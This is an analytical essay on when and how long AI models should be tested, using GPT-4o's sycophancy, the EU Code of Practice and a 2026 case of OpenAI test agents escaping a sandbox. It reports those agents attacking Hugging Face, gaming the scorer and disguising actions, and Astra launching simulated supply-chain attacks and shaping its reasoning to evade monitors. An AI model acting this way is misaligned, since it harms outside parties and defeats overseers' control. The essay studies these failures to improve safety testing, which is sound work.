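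The most awkward difficulty is that people may like the behavior that harms them. A longer user trial of GPT-4o would probably have strengthened the case for release. Suppose users prefer the new model in 55% of side-by-side comparisons. After 400 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 60%, so the developer can't be sure that people prefer it. After 40,000, the interval runs from 54.5% to 55.5%. The developer is now sure that people prefer the model, but has learned nothing more about whether it is good for them. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with users who tire of flattery, but people who depend on a chatbot may remain satisfied with it.

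Majumdar and colleagues would look for the mistake before testing begins. They argue that red teaming of AI has become a search for flaws in the model and overlooks harms that come from how models, users and their surroundings interact. They want teams to question a system at seven stages of its life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the design stage, for example, a team should ask how people might come to rely on the system too much. For GPT-4o, one meeting before OpenAI had trained anything, with no testing, could have identified which responses users reward with a thumbs-up even though they are bad for them.

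This argument is persuasive about GPT-4o, but the question is much easier to think of afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework but no evidence that teams using it find more problems. A team that questions everything will also produce a long list of worries, most of which come to nothing. They accept that an organization need not address every risk its red team identifies.

### Making emotional reliance testable

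By October 2025 OpenAI could measure part of this problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff mapped the possible harms, estimated how often they occurred, had outside clinicians review the definitions, retrained the model and measured again. This process produced written guides to good and bad answers on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance covers people who become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

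More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

That is less agreement than it may sound, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Suppose that every answer really is either good or bad, that each clinician judges it correctly with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

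a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.71 and then to 0.77 gives values for *a* of about 82% and 87%. On these assumptions, a single clinician would mark down 13–18% of the answers from a perfect model. Ratings like these can show that one model is better than another, but they can't show that a model fails less than once in a thousand conversations. OpenAI could reduce random mistakes by having several clinicians rate each answer, but that would not resolve real differences of opinion about good care.

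The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are and how much bad answers decreased. The figures for automated tests come from OpenAI's published pass rates.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad answers: automated tests | 90% | 61% | 95% |
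| Fall in bad answers: real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in bad answers: clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The plaintiffs' petition says OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.15% of that is about a million people. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially because rare events are hard to count. For example, if 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so most of the people it flags will be false positives.

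The improvements are probably real, but the automated tests make them look larger than they are. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. The clinicians found smaller improvements, but their figures are not directly comparable with the others. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the other two measures was the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

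OpenAI also ran the new tests on that August version. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version passed 51% of the emotional reliance test and 27% of the mental health test, while the October update passed 98% and 93%. The tests did not exist when the August version was released, so OpenAI had released another default model without these measures of how it treated dependent or delusional users, more than three months after withdrawing the sycophantic one. OpenAI has since added both areas to its standard tests for new models.

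In 2026 OpenAI turned to harm that builds up over time. In February it announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI reported that its updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations.

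OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, but a safe-response rate that rises by half can't have started above 67%. Yet in October OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The models and the scenarios may both have changed, but the most likely explanation is that the newer tests were harder. A high score on this kind of test may depend as much on the test's difficulty as on the model. The May work also covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT has become better at handling emotional reliance that develops over months.

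### Ways to find such harms earlier

An obvious way to look for unlisted harms is to let a varied group of people use a model freely. OpenAI's hands-on testers were doing something like this in April 2025, although they were its own model designers and not a varied group. Free exploration produces impressions, which tend to be given less weight than numbers, but a developer can count them. If ten testers independently compared an update with the previous version, and each typically felt uneasy about one harmless update in ten, the chance that four or more would feel uneasy about a harmless update would be only about 1.3%. The testers would have to answer before talking to one another, since otherwise four complaints may be one complaint repeated. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers took part or how many had doubts.

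Simulated conversations can replace some of the calendar time that testing for slow harms seems to require. One model can play a user and hold months' worth of conversation with another model in a day. However, simulated users behave more or less as their designers expect, and they can't show whether a real person's life gets worse. They can still test the model's side of the conversation, such as whether it keeps disagreeing with a user after 200 messages. OpenAI based its October test of long conversations on real-world scenarios, which makes the simulations somewhat less dependent on what its staff can imagine.

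OpenAI's promise to block launches on testers' judgement amounts to a veto. It could let the taste of a few employees override the preferences of thousands of users, and nervous testers could block every launch. Making the veto temporary would avoid most of these problems. Holding the April update for a week while colleagues investigated the testers' unease would have delayed only a minor update. A bigger worry is that OpenAI will drop the veto under commercial pressure. Its announcement doesn't name who can block a launch or who can overrule them.

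Releasing an update to a small group first may not reveal harm. OpenAI had already tried this update on a small number of users, and they liked it. A small release also exposes its first users to whatever the tests missed. It is much more useful if the developer looks for harm as well as approval, by checking a sample of conversations against the clinicians' definitions and asking people what has changed. The alpha phase would provide some of this, although volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. The groups would also have to grow in steps. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of including even one case. That is a very large trial, but less than a thousandth of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released the update to everyone over two days.

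## OpenAI's 2026 agents, a test that did harm and a release withheld

OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery after releasing the update. In July 2026, its models did harm during testing, before release. About 700 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

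The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and relied on a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages.

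The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that protect the public version, and on a research prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a developer that tests only models it is about to launch would not have tested it.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report shows that staff had several chances to stop the agents:

| 2026 | What happened |
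|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop the run |
| 4–6 July | The shared service failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of it, and by 6 July they had rebuilt it |
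| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved |

The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI had no rule requiring anyone to act on its output. The people in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that agents were passing messages to one another. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

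OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

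Many of these agents had tasks that may be unsolvable. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to copy. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours they found a way to produce a passing answer for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got the answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

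METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because it asked for more complete data and OpenAI agreed. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, so METR's findings are not evidence that the fixes will work. METR took no payment but used free model access worth about $400,000. It says the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

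### When testing should begin

After the attack, Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that outside testing should happen during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, as quoted by Axios. He said a capable model with bad aims will already do harm in training or in internal tests.

Hobbhahn's company would gain work from this change, but the evidence from OpenAI supports him. Agents were already leaving notes for one another in May, during training. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype, it found that as training went on, the model more often probed systems it should not have touched. Training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. Testers who looked only once, early in the run, might have seen little of this behavior, so they would have had to test successive checkpoints.

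OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and its internal use was then restricted for a period.

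Other developers may not see a need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought it could avoid a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

A test at release is still necessary, because much of what the public will use doesn't exist until then. OpenAI found that adding its commercial product's prompt and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym, so a result from the model in training could be that far off for the product. Users also bring their own attacks and vulnerabilities. Monitoring during training would not have shown how people would respond to GPT-4o's flattery, and the jailbreak that beat Anthropic's filters came from the public.

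Testing during training mainly protects people outside the company from an unreleased model, while testing at release protects customers and the people those customers might harm, so a developer can't save time by doing only one. Early tests also carry a risk, since they put models with fewer safeguards into environments that may not contain them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder.

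### What a test needs to be safe to run

Other testers besides OpenAI also lost control of models in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had found similar breaches in its misconfigured evaluations, and UK AISI had trouble with a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access.

| Tester | How models reached the internet | What they did there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | exploited flaws in a shared service | attacked Hugging Face and used other companies' services without permission |
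| Anthropic | misconfigured tests, from April | breached three real organizations |
| UK AISI | the institute gave them access | acted outside the test's limits in 19 recorded events |

According to OpenAI, UK AISI wanted its agents to download tools and work in conditions close to those of a human attacker. It named the simulated networks they could attack and disabled the filters that normally block hacking. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions went after real targets. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

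A written boundary is too weak to be the only barrier. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute is reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model obeying instructions. The institute is also tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent as it acts.

A physical or software barrier can also fail when enough agents try it. Suppose each agent has a probability p of escaping and N agents work independently. The chance that at least one gets out is

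1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. A second barrier that fails equally rarely, and independently of the first, cuts that to about 0.02%. This is why OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around its riskiest tests.

The calculation works only if the barriers and the agents are independent, and in July neither was. The service that supplied software also gave the agents a route to the internet and a place to share what they learned, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. OpenAI has removed that service from the research environment it used for these tests. Running fewer agents at once would also help, but OpenAI would need more time to collect the same number of results.

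A safe test also needs someone with a duty to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this in hindsight, and staff let the run continue after receiving an alert in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the new monitor.

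The choice of tasks is harder to fix. Removing all 198 unsolved tasks would probably have kept most of the agents off the message board, but it would also have removed the tasks best suited to revealing a new ability. Testers often can't tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. Instead of removing tasks, they could give an agent some credit for reporting that it is stuck, so that cheating isn't the only way to score.

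Testers also need a record that the model can't alter. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. If it had, the company could have lost both control of the test and the evidence of what happened.

### A simulated attack by Astra

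Testers can avoid harming anybody by simulating the outside world. UK AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra, using other language models to invent the response to every action. Astra faced difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The institute wanted to see whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on.

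The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off. Some of the gap may reflect skill, since a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts.

Instructions made a large difference. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 60 runs are 12%, so the 29.2% must come from different runs or a different way of counting. Even the lower rate is high for a test with many agents, since 20,000 runs would produce about 80 attacks.

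Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But UK AISI notes that in real incidents, other models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their limits. UK AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

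OpenAI's own test suggested the opposite. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a tempting target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had trained away the specific faults seen in July without fixing their cause. Its main evidence is that Astra's advantage over Sol shrinks to a factor of two or three in realistic work settings.

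The shrinking advantage is weak evidence by itself, because those settings test different behaviour and serious misconduct was already rare in them. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, for example, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34. UK AISI's result is better evidence for the post's argument, because the institute built a new test of a closely related fault and Astra did worse on it than its predecessor. A developer that turns an incident into a test should keep the test but also ask somebody else to write one its staff haven't seen.

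### Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest threshold, "Critical", for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, and voluntarily told the White House.

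On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model. Outside testers at Irregular also found a large increase in ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the easier tasks in a set of realistic attacks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra.

OpenAI gave most users a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. It gave a small group of testers the full abilities and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every outside use of Astra with tools. The finding that Astra was Critical changed the conditions of release and delayed it by some weeks, but did not prevent it.

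The system card contains other findings that could have counted against release. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes monitoring less reliable. Apollo had three days with the model and found little misbehaviour. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another, Astra wrote about being tested, so Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. OpenAI went ahead because its own tests showed that Astra respected limits better than Sol did.

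Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These two decisions may follow a sensible principle. A company can keep a dangerous skill away from most customers by filtering requests and checking who is asking. It can't do the same with a tendency to exceed instructions, which could affect any customer who gives the model an ordinary task. But UK AISI had found Astra exceeding its scope too, and OpenAI published that finding on the day of the release. Both conditions for the Critical threshold concern what a model can do, and neither limits how often it may exceed its instructions. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it used for Astra, outsiders could see roughly how much of this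 behavior it accepts in a model it releases.

OpenAI made both decisions itself, and no external evaluator could block either release. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. In August, OpenAI slowed down as its framework required, but it was already rewriting the framework that month. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad result at a commercial cost, though it could weigh that cost differently next time.

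### Evaluators on the inside

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could watch a model as it develops and could test checkpoints that the company never releases, which is close to what Hobbhahn wants. The evaluator would also depend less on the few days before a launch.

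METR's six days at OpenAI suggest how embedding evaluators in a company could help. The team could question staff and request more data when it noticed that what it had was incomplete. But OpenAI still chose what METR could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information from its report. Embedding evaluators would leave those powers with the company unless the contract removed them. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

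Having evaluators on site doesn't determine how much testing they do, so a useful pledge would also state how many there are, which models they can test, and what happens when they object.

### Safety cases before training

A company could also have to justify a large training run before starting it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so developers would have to explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as to release.

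OpenAI did something similar with its largest run in August. It paused the run while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. When it restarted the run, OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place. A full safety case would also explain why meeting those requirements makes the run safe enough. It would have to address a gap in the evidence too, because a larger run may produce a model with abilities that models from the smaller runs lacked.

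The claims in a safety case imply how much testing is needed, even though it sets no fixed amount. For a developer to claim that a run with 20,000 agents has less than a 5% chance of any escape, each agent's chance must be below about 2.6 in a million. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence would take nearly 1.2 million independent trials without an escape, using agents as capable as those in the real run. Few developers could do that before every run, and the trials would be dangerous if the sandbox leaked. The developer would have to rely mostly on the design of the environment, for example by showing that the machines have no internet connection, and use adversarial testing to look for mistakes in that claim.

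## The European code and its 20 business days

A developer that follows the European Union's Code of Practice must explain to a regulator in detail why the risks from each of its most advanced models are acceptable, which is close to writing a safety case. Under the Code, testers should also have at least 20 business days for most tests.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Broadly, a systemic risk comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Act doesn't specify how long or how deep the testing must be.

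Independent experts filled in that detail in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The signatories listed on the Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as xAI, which signed only this chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

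CSET writes that following the Code brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the Code's first page says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What testers should get

Appendix 3 of the chapter covers the tests, and its terms on resources apply to both the developer's own evaluators and outsiders. Testers should have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives 20 business days only as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

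| Resource | What testers should have |
|---|---|
| Access | where appropriate, the model's activations, raw output scores and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | where appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results |
| Expertise | technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD, a widely used evaluation of their own, or three years' work in the field |
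| Computing power | enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Staff and engineering | adequate staffing, and help with finding bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is |

The code's qualifications for red teamers are only indicative, whereas the rules for attack tests on European banks set mandatory ones. The code's flexibility helps red teaming because a gifted attacker without a PhD can still take part.

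The code sets no number for "adequate staffing", so 20 business days can mean very different amounts of work. At eight hours a day, one person would work 160 hours and thirty people would work 4,800, about as many as in Anthropic's private bounty.

Another part of the Code suggests how much effort a serious attacker might make. When developers plan how to protect a model from theft, they must consider groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If "several" means three, that is roughly 5,000 hours of work, and a developer would need more than 30 full-time testers to match it in 20 business days. People who want to misuse a model may be less organized than thieves, but Appendix 3 requires developers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers in their own risk scenarios. A small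 team may not be able to do that in four weeks.

Signatories must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and must consider public mental health when they list risks. Either requirement might have prompted a test for flattery in GPT-4o, but neither guarantees one. Only four risks are compulsory: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

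Signatories must fully test a model before putting it on the market. During development, they can use lighter tests that don't have to meet Appendix 3. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would probably have needed only the lighter tests, since OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI would still have had to judge the prototype's risks acceptable before continuing to develop it.

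### When a developer can do without outsiders

The Code requires independent external evaluators to test for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

A developer can leave them out if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full process and been found acceptable. The new model must introduce no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. Developers can disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

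This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a month of tests for every minor update, but it works only for risks the developer already measures. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o might well have qualified, because its test scores were good and OpenAI expected the changes to be subtle.

The exemption could also let risk build up over several releases. The text leaves it unclear whether a model that skipped outside testing can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, and ten successive models each score 2% higher than the last, the tenth would score 22% higher than the model that outsiders tested. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could prevent this by requiring the reference model to be one that outsiders have tested.

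The other exception covers developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable. A developer that runs such a call and then gives the evaluator 20 business days needs to begin about eight weeks before launch. The Code has no rule on how attractive the offer must be, so a developer that offers poor access might get few replies and qualify for the exception.

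### What the Model Report records

The developer sends its evidence to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Among other things, it must contain:

- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins, and what would make that reasoning fail
- how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results that bear on the risks, and how staff ran and scored the tests
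- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the access and other resources that inside and outside testers had
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or the reason for having none
- the safeguards and their limitations
- how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months

The AI Office should be able to see far more than most developers publish, including how many attempts lay behind a clean result. The public will see less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

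Five samples are too few to check a developer's scoring. If an automatic grader wrongly passed one answer in ten, five random samples would include none of its mistakes 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for any test that a release depends on.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to include the case for release but not the detailed test results, so the Office might not see the results until three weeks after launch. Even when the full report arrives on time, the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

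Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their reasoning, and send the new version within five business days of approving it. For their most capable models they must also update it at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is less than a month away.

### Counting the days

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the Code. That left 20 business days before the release on 7 August, counting 10 July. METR shared its preliminary results on the 17th business day and describes the work as taking three weeks, or 15 business days. GPT-5 therefore meets the Code's example of 20 business days only if the count covers access rather than work. The Code's wording favours counting work, because the time is for designing, debugging, running and analysing tests. But the developer can hardly be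 blamed if an evaluator with access chooses to stop early.

UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20 business days in the Code's example. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because the example illustrates what is usually appropriate. A shorter period can be appropriate if the method is familiar, and UK AISI mostly reran tasks it had already built. The Code also doesn't require every outside evaluator to get the full period, so a developer could argue that several shorter evaluations and its own longer one were adequate together.

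That defence is weaker for Apollo's part of the testing. Apollo had access to Opus 4.6 for eight business days before the release and said it needed to develop new experiments. Since the time allowed for testing should reflect how new a method is, Apollo had a good claim to more than 20 business days. Anthropic could reply that it had other evidence about the model's alignment, but outsiders can't judge this properly without the Model Report.

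The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, compared outside testing at eight developers with these parts of the appendix. Four of the eight (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so a mismatch between their practice and the Code would not show that they broke a promise.

### Why 20?

The Code gives no reason for choosing 20 business days. Its other deadlines include 5, 15 and 30 business days, which are also whole working weeks, so the drafters may simply have thought four weeks was reasonable.

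The best support for the 20 business days comes from evaluators' experience. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues argue that three weeks or less is usually too short for evaluators to do more than run existing tests. METR, for example, had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and needed the first to establish which version was final. This is good evidence that one week is too short, but much weaker evidence that four weeks are enough.

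Whether they are depends on how long faults take to find. The constant-chance model used earlier for GPT-4 gives these chances of finding one before time runs out:

| Average search | Found within 3 business days | Within 20 | Within 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 business days | 45% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 20 business days | 14% | 63% | 95% |
| 60 business days | 5% | 28% | 63% |

Twenty business days are plenty for finding faults that usually take a week to find, but clearly too few for faults that usually take three months. Nobody has published enough dated findings to show how long serious faults usually take. That time also depends on the number of testers, their skill and their access, so no single time limit can suit every test.

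Model Reports have to describe the resources that testers received, which under Appendix 3 include time. If the AI Office also asked for the date of every serious finding, it could see after a few dozen releases whether testers had stopped finding serious faults by the fourth week. If they were still finding them on day 19, the Office would have a strong case for a longer period.

### Measuring access instead of days

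Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the three standards that the Code accepts as "appropriate".

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | best practice | state of the art | more innovative |
| Access to the model | inputs, outputs and written reasoning, including a helpful-only version | also further training and output probabilities | also full access to activations and filters |
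| Information | minimal | substantial | comprehensive |
| Business days | at least 20 | at least 20 | more than 20 |
| Might suit | minor updates, low-risk models | significant jumps in ability | step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The scheme gives developers and evaluators common terms, which would make system cards easier to compare. It is less useful for deciding how long testing should last, because the first two levels have the same minimum even though evaluators have more to do at the second. Charnock and colleagues also treat the 20 days as a requirement, which goes further than the Code's wording, and they found no developer that had given outsiders longer. The minimum at their lowest level is therefore as much time as any outside evaluator seems to have had.

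They think developers can partly make up for a short testing period by giving evaluators better access. Output probabilities, for example, let an evaluator get a precise estimate from fewer samples. But they don't consider time and access interchangeable, since evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access.

Under the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Basing access on the question being tested is a better principle than setting a fixed number of days. An evaluator testing whether a model hides its intentions might need its activations, while one testing whether it knows a dangerous recipe might need just a helpful-only version. But the two sides can disagree about what is sufficient, and the developer usually has more bargaining power,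 whereas anyone can check whether an evaluator had 20 days.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit of a whole company can provide. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors use more confidential information and trust the company's statements less. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

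More time alone would have done little to raise METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on this scale. To reach a higher level, METR would have needed a way to check OpenAI's answers to its questions.

### Industry's objections

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The complaint about uncertainty is partly fair, because the Code so often uses the words "adequate" and "appropriate". But precise rules would probably have had to include fixed minimums, which developers would have found harder to meet. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting said they wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance. METR (2025) has released free sample wording for the safety framework that signatories must write.

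The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they can confirm a developer's claims and add expertise. The Code requires outside testing unless the developer justifies leaving it out, so developers that have signed it have accepted more than their association recommends.

Developers also worry that evaluators could expose their secrets. An evaluator that sees output probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, and one that works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle this with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened what. Evaluators can also use many of the deeper methods through a controlled connection while the model stays on the developer's servers. These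 measures reduce the risk but take staff time to set up, and a permanent liaison for evaluators would help.

There may also be too few evaluators. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. If 15 developers each release three major models a year, and a separate outside team spends 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks for each model, the total is 3,600 team-days, or about 16 teams working all year. Companies of this size can afford that, but only a few organizations do most of the evaluations now, and launches tend to come close together. Paying evaluators to keep spare capacity would solve much of the problem.

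### Enforcement

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties apply to models released from 2 August 2025, while the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. It can now ask for information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

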